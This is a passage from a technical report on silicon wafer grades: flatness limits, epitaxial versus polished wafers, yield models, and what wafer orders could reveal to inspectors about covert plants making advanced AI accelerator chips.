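| Advanced DRAM | Immersion or EUV, NA 0.33 | 28–33nm |
| Logic or DRAM with high-NA scanners | EUV, NA 0.55 | 11nm |

The values in the table are calculated and are not the ones fabs order. Real limits for 7nm and 3nm are probably lower, because newer processes tolerate less error of every kind and multiple patterning requires accurate focus several times for one layer. Suppliers can also deliver flatter wafers, and some of their patents describe SFQR values of around 10nm. Once a polishing line can achieve such values routinely, a buyer has little reason to accept worse. Still, the calculated limits do not differ much between a 28nm fab and a 7nm fab that uses immersion, since both focus with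 the same type of lens.

Commercial listings show which flatness grades anyone can buy. *Ultra Flat Wafers*, a page from the distributor Silicon Valley Microelectronics (SVMI), lists sample 300mm grades with SFQR below 50nm, 110nm, 130nm and 250nm on 26mm by 8mm sites, and every site on the wafer must meet the limit. SVMI does not link the grades to process generations. A wafer at the 50nm limit would take up about half of an immersion scanner's depth of focus, which leaves too little for other errors in demanding layers but may be enough for coarser ones. The 250nm grade would suit only older dry scanners.

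The flatness limits in contracts between the large suppliers and the fabs remain confidential. An inspector with access to them could compare the SFQR limit a new customer ordered with those of known 28nm, 7nm and DRAM fabs, if the site size, the edge exclusion and the share of sites that must pass were also known. An order for about 10nm might indicate high-NA lithography, but this would be of little use against a covert plant, because the delivery of a high-NA scanner would attract attention long before the first wafers arrived. A plant with second-hand immersion scanners could order the same flatness as an ordinary 28nm fab, though it would lose some yield if its process needed flatter wafers.

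## Epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for memory

A wafer either has an epitaxial layer or it doesn't, whereas flatness limits differ by a few nanometres between buyers. The industry's rule of thumb is that logic makers buy epitaxial wafers and memory makers buy polished ones. If everyone followed it, the wafer type on an invoice would be enough to distinguish a plant making accelerator dies from one making HBM. The rule works fairly well for the most advanced chips, but many fabs that make nothing advanced also buy epitaxial wafers.

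### Growing the layer

The supplier starts with a finished polished wafer, which engineers call the substrate. A robot sets it on a rotating disc in a quartz chamber, and lamps heat it to about 1100°C or more. In air, bare silicon grows an oxide film about a nanometre thick, and silicon atoms landing on oxide would form a jumble of small crystals. The supplier therefore bakes the wafer in hydrogen first, which turns the oxide into gas and carries it away. Then trichlorosilane, mixed with a large excess of hydrogen, flows over the wafer:

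SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

Polysilicon producers deposit silicon from the same gas, but on a clean single-crystal surface the arriving atoms move about until they settle into the lattice, so the new layer continues the crystal beneath it. The layer grows by a few micrometres a minute.

Older recipes used other gases and temperatures. *Silicon Epitaxial Growth on N+ Substrate for CMOS Products* (1987) covers layers grown from silicon tetrachloride at 1200°C and from dichlorosilane at 1100°C, and found the fewest tiny defects in layers grown slowly at high temperature. Slow growth raises the cost per wafer because an epitaxial reactor for 300mm wafers usually handles one wafer at a time.

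At these temperatures, the growth speed depends mainly on how fast the gas reaches the surface, so the supplier controls thickness by controlling the gas flow. A trace of diborane in the gas adds boron to the layer, and phosphine adds phosphorus. According to Siltronic's *Epitaxial wafers*, the purpose of the process is to set the layer's properties independently of the substrate's.

A polished wafer has whatever doping its part of the ingot happened to receive. Boron prefers the melt to the crystal, so it builds up in the crucible as the ingot grows. After a fraction f of the melt has solidified, the concentration in the new crystal is

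C = kC₀(1 − f)^(k−1)

where C₀ is the starting concentration in the melt and k is about 0.8 for boron. When 80% of the melt has solidified, C is 0.2^(−0.2) ≈ 1.38 times its value at the top of the ingot, so the resistivity is about 28% lower. An epitaxial supplier can give every wafer nearly the same value. Okmetic's *300 mm Epitaxial (EPI) silicon wafers* advertises layers for logic with resistivity uniform to within 1% and thickness to within 0.5%.

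### Defects that epitaxy adds

The epitaxial layer covers the pits that voids leave in a polished surface, but growing it can introduce larger defects. If a particle or a speck of oxide remains on the substrate, atoms around it may stack in the wrong order, creating a stacking fault that widens as the layer thickens. On the usual wafer orientation, the fault reaches the surface as a square with sides √2 times the layer's thickness, so a speck of a few tens of nanometres under a 3µm layer can produce a square about 4.2µm wide. At a fin spacing of 30nm, that square covers about 140 fins. Particles can also leave mounds in the layer. ITRS called epitaxial processes "defect magnifiers" for this reason. It separated large defects from small ones on epitaxial wafers at an admittedly arbitrary size of 1µm.

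The epitaxial layer can also make the polished wafer less flat. Silicon grows at different speeds on the differently oriented faces of the rounded edge, and gas that gets under the rim deposits silicon on the back, which raises the front surface when the scanner's chuck clamps the wafer. If a 3µm layer is 1% thinner near the edge, the surface there drops by 30nm, about equal to the site-flatness limit calculated above for 5nm logic. Suppliers can compensate by polishing a slight opposite shape into the substrate, but this works only if the reactor's errors are the same each time.

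### p/p+ and p/p− wafers

Engineers write the doping of an epitaxial wafer with the layer first and the substrate second. The letter p means boron doping, and n means doping with phosphorus, arsenic or antimony. A plus sign marks heavy doping and a minus sign marks light doping.

A p/p+ wafer has a layer lightly doped with boron on a heavily doped substrate. About one atom in 37 million is boron in a typical layer with a resistivity of 10 ohm-centimetres, compared with about one in 10,000 in a substrate of 0.015 ohm-centimetres. SEMI's *Epitaxial or epi silicon wafers* compares such a substrate to an electrical ground, because it conducts stray currents away from the transistors.

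Heavy doping makes the wafer harder to manufacture because boron escapes from the hot substrate into the gas and re-enters the growing layer. Suppliers often seal the back with oxide to limit this. ITRS wrote in 2011 that such seals were generally incompatible with standard manufacturing above 200mm, because they can degrade a polished back surface. Okmetic now lists 300mm p/p+ wafers with or without the seal.

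A p/p− wafer has a lightly doped layer on a lightly doped substrate, so the two differ little electrically. Shimizu, Sugino and colleagues at Hitachi proposed this structure in *A new concept of p-(n-)/p-(n) thin-film epitaxial silicon wafers* (1998) as a cheaper way to cover pits, and found that a layer 0.3–1 µm thick was enough to protect the gate oxide.

The p/p− layer is also hard to detect. In a p/p+ wafer, infrared light reflected from the layer's lower boundary gives its thickness, but a p/p− wafer has almost no optical boundary. A supplier can instead weigh the wafer before and after growth, since each micrometre of growth adds 0.165g to a 300mm wafer of about 128g. A laboratory with only the finished wafer would have to look for the sudden drop in oxygen near the surface, which usually requires destroying a sample.

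Heavy boron doping speeds up the formation of the oxygen precipitates that trap metals, so p/p− wafers lack this advantage of p/p+ wafers. Binns, Bertolini and colleagues, in *Effective Intrinsic Gettering for 200mm and 300mm P/P- Wafers*, put p/p− wafers through a 130nm logic process at Texas Instruments and placed drops of nickel solution on their backs. On ordinary wafers the nickel produced visible haze spots, showing that the silicon had not trapped it. Wafers that had received MEMC's rapid heat treatment showed no haze spots and contained 3–4 billion precipitates per cubic centimetre. MEMC sold the treatment and co-wrote the paper, but the result is consistent with the slow precipitation in other low-temperature processes. A logic maker that moves to p/p− may therefore have to order a heat treatment along with the epitaxial layer.

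### Latch-up and soft errors

Logic makers originally paid for p/p+ wafers partly to prevent latch-up. CMOS circuits place n-type and p-type transistors side by side, with the p-type ones in an n-doped region called a well. This creates an unintended p-n-p-n sequence between supply and ground that can act as a switch. If a stray current through the substrate produces a voltage drop of about 0.7V, the switch can turn on and short-circuit the chip. If the current's path has a resistance of 500 ohms, 1.4 milliamps is enough. If a heavily doped substrate a few micrometres down lowers the resistance to 25 ohms, it takes 28 milliamps.

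Soft errors are bits flipped by radiation. An alpha particle of 5 million electronvolts travels about 25µm through silicon and frees about 1.4 million electrons, enough to flip a memory cell if the transistors collect them. In heavily doped silicon, the freed electrons quickly recombine. With a 3µm epitaxial layer on a heavily doped (p+) substrate, only about an eighth of the track lies where the transistors can easily collect the charge.

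ITRS listed both benefits in 2011 but doubted that latch-up still justified the epitaxial layer, because oxide-filled trenches now separated neighbouring transistors and chip makers had other ways to dope the silicon beneath them. One was to fire boron deep into the wafer to form a buried layer. Semiconductor Digest had described this buried layer in 1999 as more effective than epitaxial wafers against brief latch-up events.

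Lower supply voltages helped too. The switch stays on only while the supply exceeds a minimum called the holding voltage. According to In Compliance Magazine's *What Are External Latch-up and Internal Latch-up?*, circuits running below 1.0V are usually below this minimum, so the core of a 5nm chip is unlikely to latch up. Circuits that exchange signals with other chips run at higher voltages and can still latch up, as can cores that the user overdrives.

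Latch-up is still a problem at 7nm, even in the core. *Single-Event Latchup in a 7-nm Bulk FinFET Technology* (2021) reports neutron and alpha-particle tests in which the holding voltage fell to 0.85V at high temperature, within 100 millivolts of the normal supply voltage. *Transient-induced Latchup (TLU) Exploration in System-Technology Co-Optimization (STCO) Scaling Era*, a research project, adds that the shrinking distance between n-type and p-type transistors raises the risk. Chip designers mostly deal with latch-up in the layout. In Compliance Magazine lists wider spacing, more frequent well connections, and guard rings, which are doped strips that intercept stray current. *Integrated Circuit with Latch-up Immunity* (2025), a patent application, describes a doped epitaxial structure that the chip maker buries beneath the transistors during fabrication.

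Intel tested whether it still needed the epitaxial layer. Aminzadeh, Ravi and colleagues (2002), in *Pseudo Epi*, reported that a polished 200mm test wafer cost 40–50% less than an epitaxial one. They annealed polished wafers in hydrogen, which removed the pits and drew boron out of the surface, leaving a lightly doped zone above more heavily doped silicon. Eight lots of chipsets made on a 180nm process gave the same yield on both types of wafer. Early versions failed electrostatic discharge tests because the designers had relied on the conductive p+ substrate to carry the surge. Intel fixed this with a new circuit design and planned to move its 130nm processors to the cheaper wafers in 2003.

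The replacement did not become the industry's norm. In 2011, ITRS still described high-performance logic as generally made on epitaxial wafers. Larger wafers may be part of the reason. A 300mm wafer resting on supports in a furnace is under about (150/100)² × (0.725/0.775) ≈ 2.1 times as much stress from its own weight as a 200mm wafer, and this stress can make the silicon slip. Aminzadeh and colleagues expected that preventing slip would add significantly to the cost.

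### What FinFETs need from the wafer

A FinFET is a transistor whose channel is a thin vertical fin with the gate on three sides. The fab forms the fins by etching trenches into the wafer, so the fins are made of the supplier's crystal. The fins and trenches occupy roughly the top 200 nm, so that layer must be free of pits and oxygen precipitates when the wafer arrives.

Doping control has become a weaker reason to buy the epitaxial layer. Fabs implant boron and phosphorus beneath the fins at concentrations a hundred or more times that of the wafer, so small variations in the wafer's doping hardly matter. Aminzadeh and colleagues noted this trend in 2002. A fab can also grow the channel itself. In *High Performance and Yield for Super Steep Retrograde Wells (SSRW)*, Moser, Stoker and colleagues (2019) implanted the wells first and then grew a silicon-based channel on top, so that the dopants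 stayed below it. They compared the result with a 14nm production process.

Most leading-edge logic appears to start on p/p− wafers, and Okmetic recommends them for logic. Their lightly doped substrate gives little protection against latch-up or soft errors, so logic makers must still be paying for the epitaxial layer mainly because its surface has no pits and very little oxygen. Polished wafers from defect-free crystal come close to this, and GlobalWafers advertises its own as having "epi-like" gate oxide.

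A small improvement in yield can justify the epitaxial layer on logic wafers because the finished wafers are so expensive. If the layer adds $50 to a blank wafer and the finished wafer sells for $15,000, it pays for itself by saving one chip in 300. A DRAM wafer has traditionally sold for a few thousand dollars, so the same layer would have to save at least one chip in 100. DRAM also has spare rows and columns to replace bad cells. The argument against using the layer for DRAM gets weaker when memory prices rise, as they did in 2025 and 2026.

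### The silicon-germanium stack in gate-all-around processes

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds several thin horizontal sheets of silicon, one above another. According to Borland (2025), the switch to these transistors began with Samsung's 3nm process in 2022, followed by 2nm processes from Samsung, TSMC and Intel. The fab makes the sheets itself, using epitaxy on wafers it has already bought.

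The fab grows alternating layers of silicon-germanium and silicon, each roughly 5–12nm thick, with three or four silicon layers. It etches the stack into fins and later removes the silicon-germanium with a chemical that barely etches silicon. This leaves silicon sheets held at their ends, and the fab fills the gaps between them with gate material. The fab grows the layers at typically 600–700°C, far below the supplier's growth temperature, because more heat would blur the boundaries between them.

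Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms. A layer with 25% germanium would naturally have a lattice about 1% wider than the silicon below it, so it grows under compression. If the stack becomes too thick or contains a flaw, the strain relaxes by forming dislocations. Defects in the wafer's surface continue upward into every sheet, which is a good reason to start with a nearly perfect one.

The finished stack is less than 100nm thick and never appears in a wafer order. Two fabs could buy identical p/p− wafers, and one could make FinFETs while the other made gate-all-around transistors. An inspector who found epitaxial reactors inside a fab wouldn't learn much either, because fabs have used them to grow the sources and drains of ordinary transistors since the 1990s, according to Borland.

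Backside power delivery may make the distinction between bought and fab-grown layers less clear. In one published method, a thin silicon-germanium film grown under a silicon cap stops the etching that removes the original wafer. Either the fab or the wafer supplier could grow that film. If suppliers took over this step, orders for wafers with a buried silicon-germanium film would be a much clearer sign of advanced logic than orders for ordinary epitaxial wafers.

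### What suppliers report about the split

SEMI (2026) reported that wafer shipments grew 5.8% in 2025, to 12,973 million square inches, and linked the growth to advanced epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for HBM. Revenue was $11.4 billion, or about 88 cents per square inch, which is $96 for the area of a 300mm wafer. These figures combine all diameters and both epitaxial and polished wafers. This is the suppliers' own account of their market, since the figures come from SEMI's group of silicon makers, whose chairman is an executive at SUMCO, a large Japanese wafer maker.

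SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, told analysts in a call transcribed by Stock Alarm that sales of polished wafers had risen relative to epitaxial ones in 2025, though SUMCO gave no volumes for either type. The shift reduced profits because epitaxial wafers earn a slightly higher margin. He said SUMCO had expanded its epitaxial capacity while many other makers expanded polished capacity, and that almost all of SUMCO's expansion was for logic at 7nm, 5nm and below. In an earlier briefing, summarized in Alpha Spread's *Sumco Corp*, SUMCO also treated demand for epitaxial wafers as logic demand and discussed memory separately.

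An AI boom should produce a shift towards polished wafers. The accelerator described earlier contains about five to nine times as much polished silicon as epitaxial silicon, depending on which wafers the memory's base dies use. Hashimoto estimated that AI already uses 500,000–600,000 DRAM wafers a month and would need 1.5 million within three to four years. AI's current DRAM use is about 7% of all 300mm wafers.

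Public figures on the most advanced wafers are vague. Alpha Spread's summary of a later SUMCO briefing puts leading-edge wafers at about 20% of SUMCO's 300mm revenue, but "leading edge" may include polished wafers for advanced DRAM. Siltronic's 2025 report describes demand by chip type (memory, logic and power), which only roughly matches wafer type.

### Epitaxial wafers outside leading-edge logic

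Okmetic recommends p/p− wafers for logic, microcontrollers, power-management chips and NOR flash, a type of memory that stores program code in appliances and cars. So a maker of car electronics could order the same 300mm structure as a maker of accelerators. Both orders would read "300mm, p/p−, epitaxial", though their limits on particles and flatness would probably differ. Other companies make Okmetic's 300mm epitaxial wafers, so an inspector reading a manufacturer's order book might see Okmetic listed as the customer instead of the fab.

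Image sensors need the epitaxial layer because they detect light in it. Red light travels about 3µm into silicon before most of it is absorbed, and near-infrared light travels much farther, so a sensor needs a thicker layer than a processor does. Most modern sensors receive light through the back, so the fab has to remove the substrate. p/p+ wafers are useful here because the chemical that removes the substrate attacks heavily doped silicon much faster than it attacks the layer. Metal atoms make pixels leak current and appear white in the dark. *Epi Wafers with Embedded Gettering* (2019) describes how Kurita, Kadono and other SUMCO engineers implant hydrocarbon molecules into the wafer to trap metals close to the pixels. A request for such a trapping layer would suggest that the wafers are for cameras.

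Power transistors use the epitaxial layer to withstand high voltage. Silicon breaks down at a field of very roughly 20V per micrometre, and in a simple design the field falls steadily to zero across the layer, so each micrometre blocks about 10V on average. A 600V transistor then needs about 60µm and a 1,200V transistor about 120µm, though more advanced designs need less. GlobalWafers lists single and multiple layers of 3–70µm for power devices, and Okmetic offers up to 120µm on 300mm wafers. Most of these layers are n-type and sit on very heavily doped n-type substrates, which reduce the transistor's resistance when it is on.

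These power wafers are easy to recognize from the order because no logic process needs a 60µm layer or an n/n++ structure. Siltronic notes that 300mm epitaxial wafers go mainly into highly integrated chips, while smaller diameters also serve power applications, so filtering by diameter already excludes many power wafers.

### Advanced logic without the layer, and memory with it

Some advanced logic has used SOI wafers instead of epitaxial ones. IBM and AMD made processors on SOI in the 2000s, and IBM continued with it at 14nm. A few contract manufacturers still offer low-power processes on SOI at 18–28nm. In 2011, ITRS expected SOI to compete with ordinary wafers for the next transistor designs, but also noted that chip makers had already built multiple-gate transistors without SOI. No company appears to have made logic at 7nm or below on SOI in large volumes.

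There is little evidence that leading-edge logic is made on polished wafers. Envalith's *SUMCO Corporation*, an automated summary of a company filing, links SUMCO's 300mm polished wafers to leading-edge logic as well as memory. The summary may be wrong, or it may refer to wafers that carry no transistors. Logic with backside power needs a second wafer as a carrier, and every fab uses polished wafers to test its equipment. It is therefore normal for a logic fab to order polished wafers.

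GlobalWafers lists p/p+ epitaxial wafers as one way to deal with metal contamination from grinding the back of flash chips, alongside a cheaper polished wafer with a heat treatment. Okmetic names HBM among the uses of its p/p+ wafers. This makes physical sense, because most of a DRAM die made on a p/p+ wafer and thinned to 50µm would still be heavily doped silicon, which traps metals. Okmetic could also mean the base die beneath the DRAM. Neither catalogue shows that a large DRAM maker buys epitaxial wafers in volume, and SEMI connects HBM with polished wafers.

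Bonding makes the boundary between logic and memory wafers less clear. SUMCO's *4Q-2024 Results* (2025) describes advanced NAND as one memory wafer joined to one logic wafer, and image sensors as a pixel wafer joined to two logic wafers. HBM stacks DRAM on a logic base die. A memory company that starts ordering epitaxial wafers could therefore be making control circuits for storage chips, HBM base dies or logic for other customers.

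The table gives the usual pattern. The thicknesses for image sensors and power devices come largely from suppliers' catalogues. Those for logic are typical values, and current contracts may specify thinner layers.

| Chip type | Usual wafer | Layer thickness | Doping (layer/substrate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic, including accelerator dies | Epitaxial | About 1–4µm | p/p− |
| Microcontrollers, older logic, NOR flash | Epitaxial or polished | About 1–6µm | p/p− or p/p+ |
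| Low-power and radio logic | SOI or epitaxial | SOI film of 8–300nm | Lightly doped film on oxide |
| DRAM, including HBM | Polished | None | Light p-type throughout |
| NAND flash | Polished | None | Light p-type throughout |
| Image sensors | Epitaxial | About 3–20µm | p/p+, n/p+ or several layers |
| Power transistors | Epitaxial or float-zone | 3–120µm | n/n++, or n layers on p++ |
| Interposers and carriers | Polished | None | Rarely critical |

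Published figures do not show how many 300mm wafers have an epitaxial layer. Memory uses perhaps 45% of all 300mm wafers, and if two thirds of the rest are epitaxial, about 37% of the total is epitaxial. Leading-edge logic uses about an eighth of 300mm wafers, nearly all of them epitaxial. A 300mm epitaxial wafer would then have about a one in three chance of becoming leading-edge logic, compared with one in eight for a 300mm wafer of unknown type. Excluding wafers with n-type structures or epitaxial layers thicker than about 10µm would raise the chance slightly. The remaining wafers would still include those for phone processors, laptop chips and microcontrollers.

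## Advanced chips on wafers below the usual specification

Over a fairly wide range below the top grade, most wafer properties affect how many working chips a fab gets, not whether it can make them at all. A plant could therefore make accelerators on lower-grade wafers, and an inspector who watches only for top-grade orders would miss it.

### What the 1% rule implies

ITRS based the limit for each wafer property on a 1% loss of leading-edge chips, so a wafer slightly past one limit loses slightly more than 1% of its chips to that property. The method doesn't identify any point at which chips stop working.

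ITRS warned that meeting the model's values could be "very costly" once transistor dimensions reached a few nanometres. Some chip makers also questioned how much the incoming wafer matters. In a comment that Huff and colleagues collected for the 2005 roadmap, one wrote that it "may play only a limited role in performance", because so many steps before the gate add particles of their own.

Commercial fabs still buy the best grade, because it costs little compared with the chips made on it. TrendForce's *China’s 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator with Billions in New Capacity* (2026) gives half-year sales for Lion Microelectronics, a Chinese wafer maker, that work out to about 795 yuan ($117) per 300mm epitaxial wafer and 333 yuan ($49) per polished one. The polished figure may include cheap test wafers, so the real price gap is probably smaller. Losing 1% of the chips on a finished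 wafer worth $15,000 would cost $150, more than the price of an unprocessed epitaxial wafer.

Even after recent price rises, a fab that can buy top-grade wafers openly has no financial reason to buy a lower grade. TrendForce reports that in May 2026 the three largest suppliers raised prices by 5–8% for standard 300mm wafers and by 18–22% for AI and high-performance computing wafers. A 20% rise adds about $23 to the price of a $117 wafer. A lower grade makes sense only for a plant that can't get the better wafers or doesn't want anyone to see it ordering them.

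### Five, ten and fifty times the allowed defects

In the yield model Y = exp(−DAR), multiplying the defect density D by m multiplies the exponent by m. A die with a 99% allowance therefore has a yield of

Y = 0.99^m

The table applies this to an 8 cm² accelerator die, with 65 dies on a wafer. It assumes that a wafer at the limit ends up with 0.1 killing defects per square centimetre from all sources, so about 45% of the dies work.

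| Wafer defects, as a multiple of the limit | Killing defects per wafer | Dies that escape them | Working dies per wafer | Extra wafers for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.0% | 29 | – |
| 5 | 4.4 | 95.1% | 28 | 4% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 90.4% | 27 | 9% |
| 50 | 44 | 60.5% | 18 | 64% |

A plant loses about three dies out of 29 on a wafer with ten times the allowed defects. A state could afford to use wafers with even fifty times the limit. To make 100,000 working dies a year, a plant would process about 3,400 wafers at the limit or 5,600 at fifty times the limit. At $15,000 each, the extra 2,200 wafers would cost $33 million, or about $330 per working die, while an accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

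Machine time could be a bigger problem than money. A covert plant probably has few scanners and runs them day and night, so it can't process 64% more wafers, and its output would fall by 39% instead.

Chip designers can recover part of the lost yield. Suppose 60% of the die consists of repeated blocks, with enough spares to replace any block a defect ruins. Only 40% of the defects would be fatal, and at fifty times the limit the yield would be 82% instead of 60.5%. Alternatively, the designer could split the die into four dies of 2 cm² and join them in the package. About 88% of the small dies would have no defects from the wafer, and the plant would discard only the defective ones.

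The calculation underestimates the yield loss on a poor wafer maker's wafers because it relaxes the limit on only one property. A supplier that struggles with particles is likely to struggle with flatness and metals too, and losses from independent properties multiply. If ten properties each cause five times their allowed 1% yield loss, the combined yield is 0.95^10, or about 60%, the same as for one property at fifty times its limit.

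### When the loss is no longer gradual

Surface pits can take a wafer far beyond the range in the table. The conventional wafer that Furuya and colleagues examined had enough pits for about 23 on each 8cm² die. If one pit in fifty killed a die, 64% of the dies would survive, compared with 1% if one in five did. No one appears to have published the fraction of pits that kill a die in a 5nm process, but it is unlikely to be small, since one pit can span several fins.

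Accelerator logic therefore does physically need a surface layer that is nearly free of pits, though memory and power-chip makers buy pit-free wafers too.

Damage at the wafer's edge can also ruin far more than a few dies. Semiconductor Engineering explains that edge scratches and chips concentrate stress during high-temperature steps. If the wafer breaks, the fab loses all of it and has to clean the process chamber. Large particles on the back of the wafer do less severe harm. They hold the wafer away from the chuck and create hot spots, which make etching and deposition uneven. A plant could fairly easily tolerate a few percent more dead dies, but frequent breakages would stop its machines.

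### Flatness and the long tail

Site flatness (SFQR) values follow a lognormal distribution. When a buyer accepts a looser SFQR limit, the supplier can ship wafers with higher values across the whole distribution, so the share of very bad sites grows much faster than the limit does.

Suppose a process needs an SFQR of 35nm, and the buyer's limit L applies to 98% of sites. If the logarithms of the values have a standard deviation of 0.26, as in the earlier example, and the supplier's wafers only just meet the limit, the share of sites above 35nm is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

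2.05 − ln(L/35)/0.26

Some sites above 35nm still work. The ideal calculation in ITRS multiplies the probability of failure at each value by the fraction of product with that value, then adds the results. Suppose, for illustration, that one site in five fails between 35nm and 50nm, and every site fails above 50nm. An 800mm² die covers about four sites of 26mm by 8mm, and one failed site ruins the die.

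| Limit for 98% of sites | Sites above 35nm | Sites that fail | 800mm² dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35nm | 2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 40nm | 6% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 45nm | 14% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 50nm | 25% | 6.6% | 24% |

Raising the limit by 43%, from 35nm to 50nm, produces about fifteen times as many failing sites. The gap between the two groups of buyers in the 2005 survey was similar, so the relaxed group must have either had a larger focus margin or been willing to lose more chips.

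In practice, bad sites cluster near the rim, so several fall in the same die, whereas the last column assumes they are scattered at random. About ten of the 65 accelerator dies reach into the outer 10mm of the wafer. If all the failing sites were there, the plant would lose at most those ten dies, or 15%. It could also skip them to save scanner time.

Edge specifications are strict largely because fabs want to sell the outermost dies. Huff and colleagues note that the roadmap's factory planners, who counted dies per wafer, set the width of the unusable band at the rim to 1mm when some SOI wafers couldn't meet that value. Narrowing the band from 3mm to 1mm frees up an additional 2.6% or so of the wafer's area. That extra area is worth a lot to a company that processes a million wafers a year, but a small secret plant could do without it.

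### What a fab can restore

Fabs can correct some wafer properties after delivery. Cleaning is the simplest example, and every fab already does it. ITRS cited a 95% removal rate for surface iron.

Reclaiming can also improve a wafer's flatness. Shanghai Advanced Silicon Technology's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the company's prospectus, describes a routine trade in reclaimed wafers. Reclaimers remove impurities and surface defects from used test wafers until their flatness and particle counts match those of new wafers. Each round makes the wafer thinner, which limits how many times it can be reclaimed.

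Reclaiming does not change the crystal beneath the surface. According to Shanghai Advanced Silicon Technology, wafer makers cut test wafers from the lower-quality ends of the ingot. A reclaimed test wafer can therefore have the surface of a production wafer but the wrong resistivity or oxygen content.

| Property | What can change after delivery | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Surface particles and metals | Cleaning removes most of them | Metals that have already diffused inwards |
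| Pits | Annealing fills them, or a new layer covers them | Voids deeper in the wafer |
| Flatness and nanotopography | Further polishing, or selection | A thinner wafer after polishing |
| Epitaxial layer | A fab or another company can add one | The substrate beneath it |
| Oxygen precipitates | Heat treatment can change their number | The total oxygen available |
| Doping | Implants or a new layer reset it near the surface | Resistivity of the bulk |
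| Large dislocations | Nothing practical | Everything |
| Diameter and orientation | Nothing practical | Everything |

The fixed properties hardly distinguish advanced wafers from ordinary ones, because nearly all 300mm wafers for logic and memory have the same crystal orientation, fairly similar oxygen content and no large dislocations. Leading-edge wafers differ mainly in their low particle counts, flatness, pit-free surface and epitaxial layer, and a determined buyer can add or improve all of these.

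Adding the epitaxial layer inside a chip plant would be awkward. Leading-edge fabs need their epitaxial reactors for films a few nanometres thick, and growing several micrometres on every wafer would take up much of that capacity. It would be easier to send polished wafers to a company that specializes in growing the layer. The original wafer supplier would then have no record of an epitaxial order.

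### Choosing the best of an ordinary batch

A plant can also buy ordinary wafers and keep only the best ones. Semiconductor Engineering notes that chip makers may inspect incoming wafers a second time, because shipping can add particles, and that software can automatically reject the riskiest ones. Chip makers do this to protect yield, but the same machines could sort a cheap batch into grades.

If 30% of the wafers in an ordinary batch met a leading-edge limit, the plant would have to buy about 3.3 wafers for each one it used. At $100 each, that would raise the cost of a usable blank to about $330, roughly 2% of the value of the finished wafer. The plant could use the rejected wafers as test wafers, which every fab needs in large numbers, or make older chips on them if it had a legitimate business.

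Selection works when wafers vary enough that some of them pass. This is plausible for particle counts and flatness, but selection can't produce an epitaxial layer that no wafer in the batch has. It also requires inspection tools that can measure what the plant needs, and the best of these are scarce and easier to track than blank wafers.

### 7nm-class chips on wafers from new suppliers

China is the most likely place to find advanced chips on wafers from less experienced suppliers. Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026) reports that the government wants domestic suppliers to provide more than 70% of the silicon wafers that Chinese chip makers use. David Dai of Bernstein Research estimated that they met about half of the demand for 300mm wafers in 2025. SMIC has asked its chip-design customers to accept domestic wafers so that it can validate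 them across different products.

Eswin, based in Xi'an, is the largest of the new suppliers. It lists SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two biggest contract manufacturers, among its major customers, and says it also supplies TSMC and Micron. These statements don't identify the grade of the wafers. TSMC runs many older lines alongside its leading-edge ones, and a fab can buy test wafers from a supplier for years before using that supplier's wafers in production.

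China could also reach the 70% target without using domestic wafers for any of its advanced chips. Nikkei Asia reports that Eswin expects a capacity of 1.2 million wafers a month to cover 40% of Chinese demand, which implies total demand of about three million. The 30% left for foreign suppliers would be about 900,000 wafers a month, nearly as many as all the world's leading-edge logic fabs use. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that domestic wafers are basically sufficient for mature and legacy chips, but that some advanced production still depends on the leading foreign suppliers.

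Both SMIC and Hua Hong reportedly make 7nm-class chips, but the public reports don't connect those chips to particular wafers. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found SMIC's first 7nm process in a Bitcoin-mining chip in 2022. It later wrote that the process had suffered from yield problems, but didn't name a wafer supplier. Mining chips would be a poor test of wafer quality because they are usually small. Even on a wafer with fifty times the defect limit for an accelerator die, about 99% of 20mm² dies would have no defects from the wafer.

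Hua Hong has begun 7nm production with Huawei's involvement, according to a Reuters report relayed in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Without EUV scanners, Hua Hong has to expose some layers several times, which heise notes lowers yield, so a low yield there would not be evidence of bad wafers.

Shanghai Advanced Silicon Technology, which makes 200mm and 300mm wafers, acknowledged in its prospectus that it trails the leading international companies and warned that it could fall further behind if its research fails to keep up with the demands of smaller processes. Its accumulated losses reached about 4 billion yuan by the end of 2024, and it planned to use part of the money from its share sale to expand production of 300mm epitaxial wafers. These losses suggest that some investors will fund domestic supply well before it is profitable.

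Qualification is slow even for established suppliers. GlobalWafers' 300mm plant in Texas is meant to supply wafers for leading-edge, mature and memory chips, according to NIST's *GlobalWafers (Texas)*. The trade journalist LaPedus reported in *Taiwan Firm Boosts U.S. Silicon Wafer Industry* that the plant shipped its first wafers in early 2025 and that GlobalWafers was still qualifying its wafers that summer. In January 2026, DIGITIMES described its shipments as small but growing. A covert chip plant could accept wafers after much less testing, though it would discover any problems in its own finished chips.

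No controlled comparison of wafers from an established supplier and a new one appears to be public for 7nm-class or more advanced chips. Such a comparison would use both suppliers' wafers to make the same chip in the same fab over the same period. Fabs normally run these split tests when they qualify a supplier, so the data almost certainly exist, but neither the fab nor the supplier has a reason to publish them.

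Outside estimates of yield are too imprecise to show whether a fab is using wafers below the usual specification. Suppose a 7nm process without EUV has 0.3 killing defects per square centimetre, three times the figure used above. About 9.1% of 8cm² dies would work, ignoring spare blocks. Wafers with ten times the allowed defects would reduce this to 8.3%. Analysts who estimate a Chinese fab's yield from product shipments could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they would not detect so small a difference.

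The closest published test is Intel's 2002 comparison of annealed polished wafers with epitaxial ones, which found equal yields. But the test used 180nm chipsets far smaller than an accelerator die, so it can't show how many 8cm² dies would work on a cheaper wafer at 5nm.

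## What orders, customs codes and statistics show about wafer grade

Analysts can't work out from a fab's output which wafers it used, but the wafers' seller and buyer know. Freight companies, customs officers and statisticians each learn a little about the sale, but the detail drops off quickly along the way.

| Record | Who holds it | What it normally contains |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase specification | Supplier and fab | Every agreed limit, with the test method |
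| Certificate for each lot | Supplier and fab | Measured values for the properties the fab asked about |
| Invoice | Supplier, fab, banks, shippers | Part number, quantity, price, usually the diameter |
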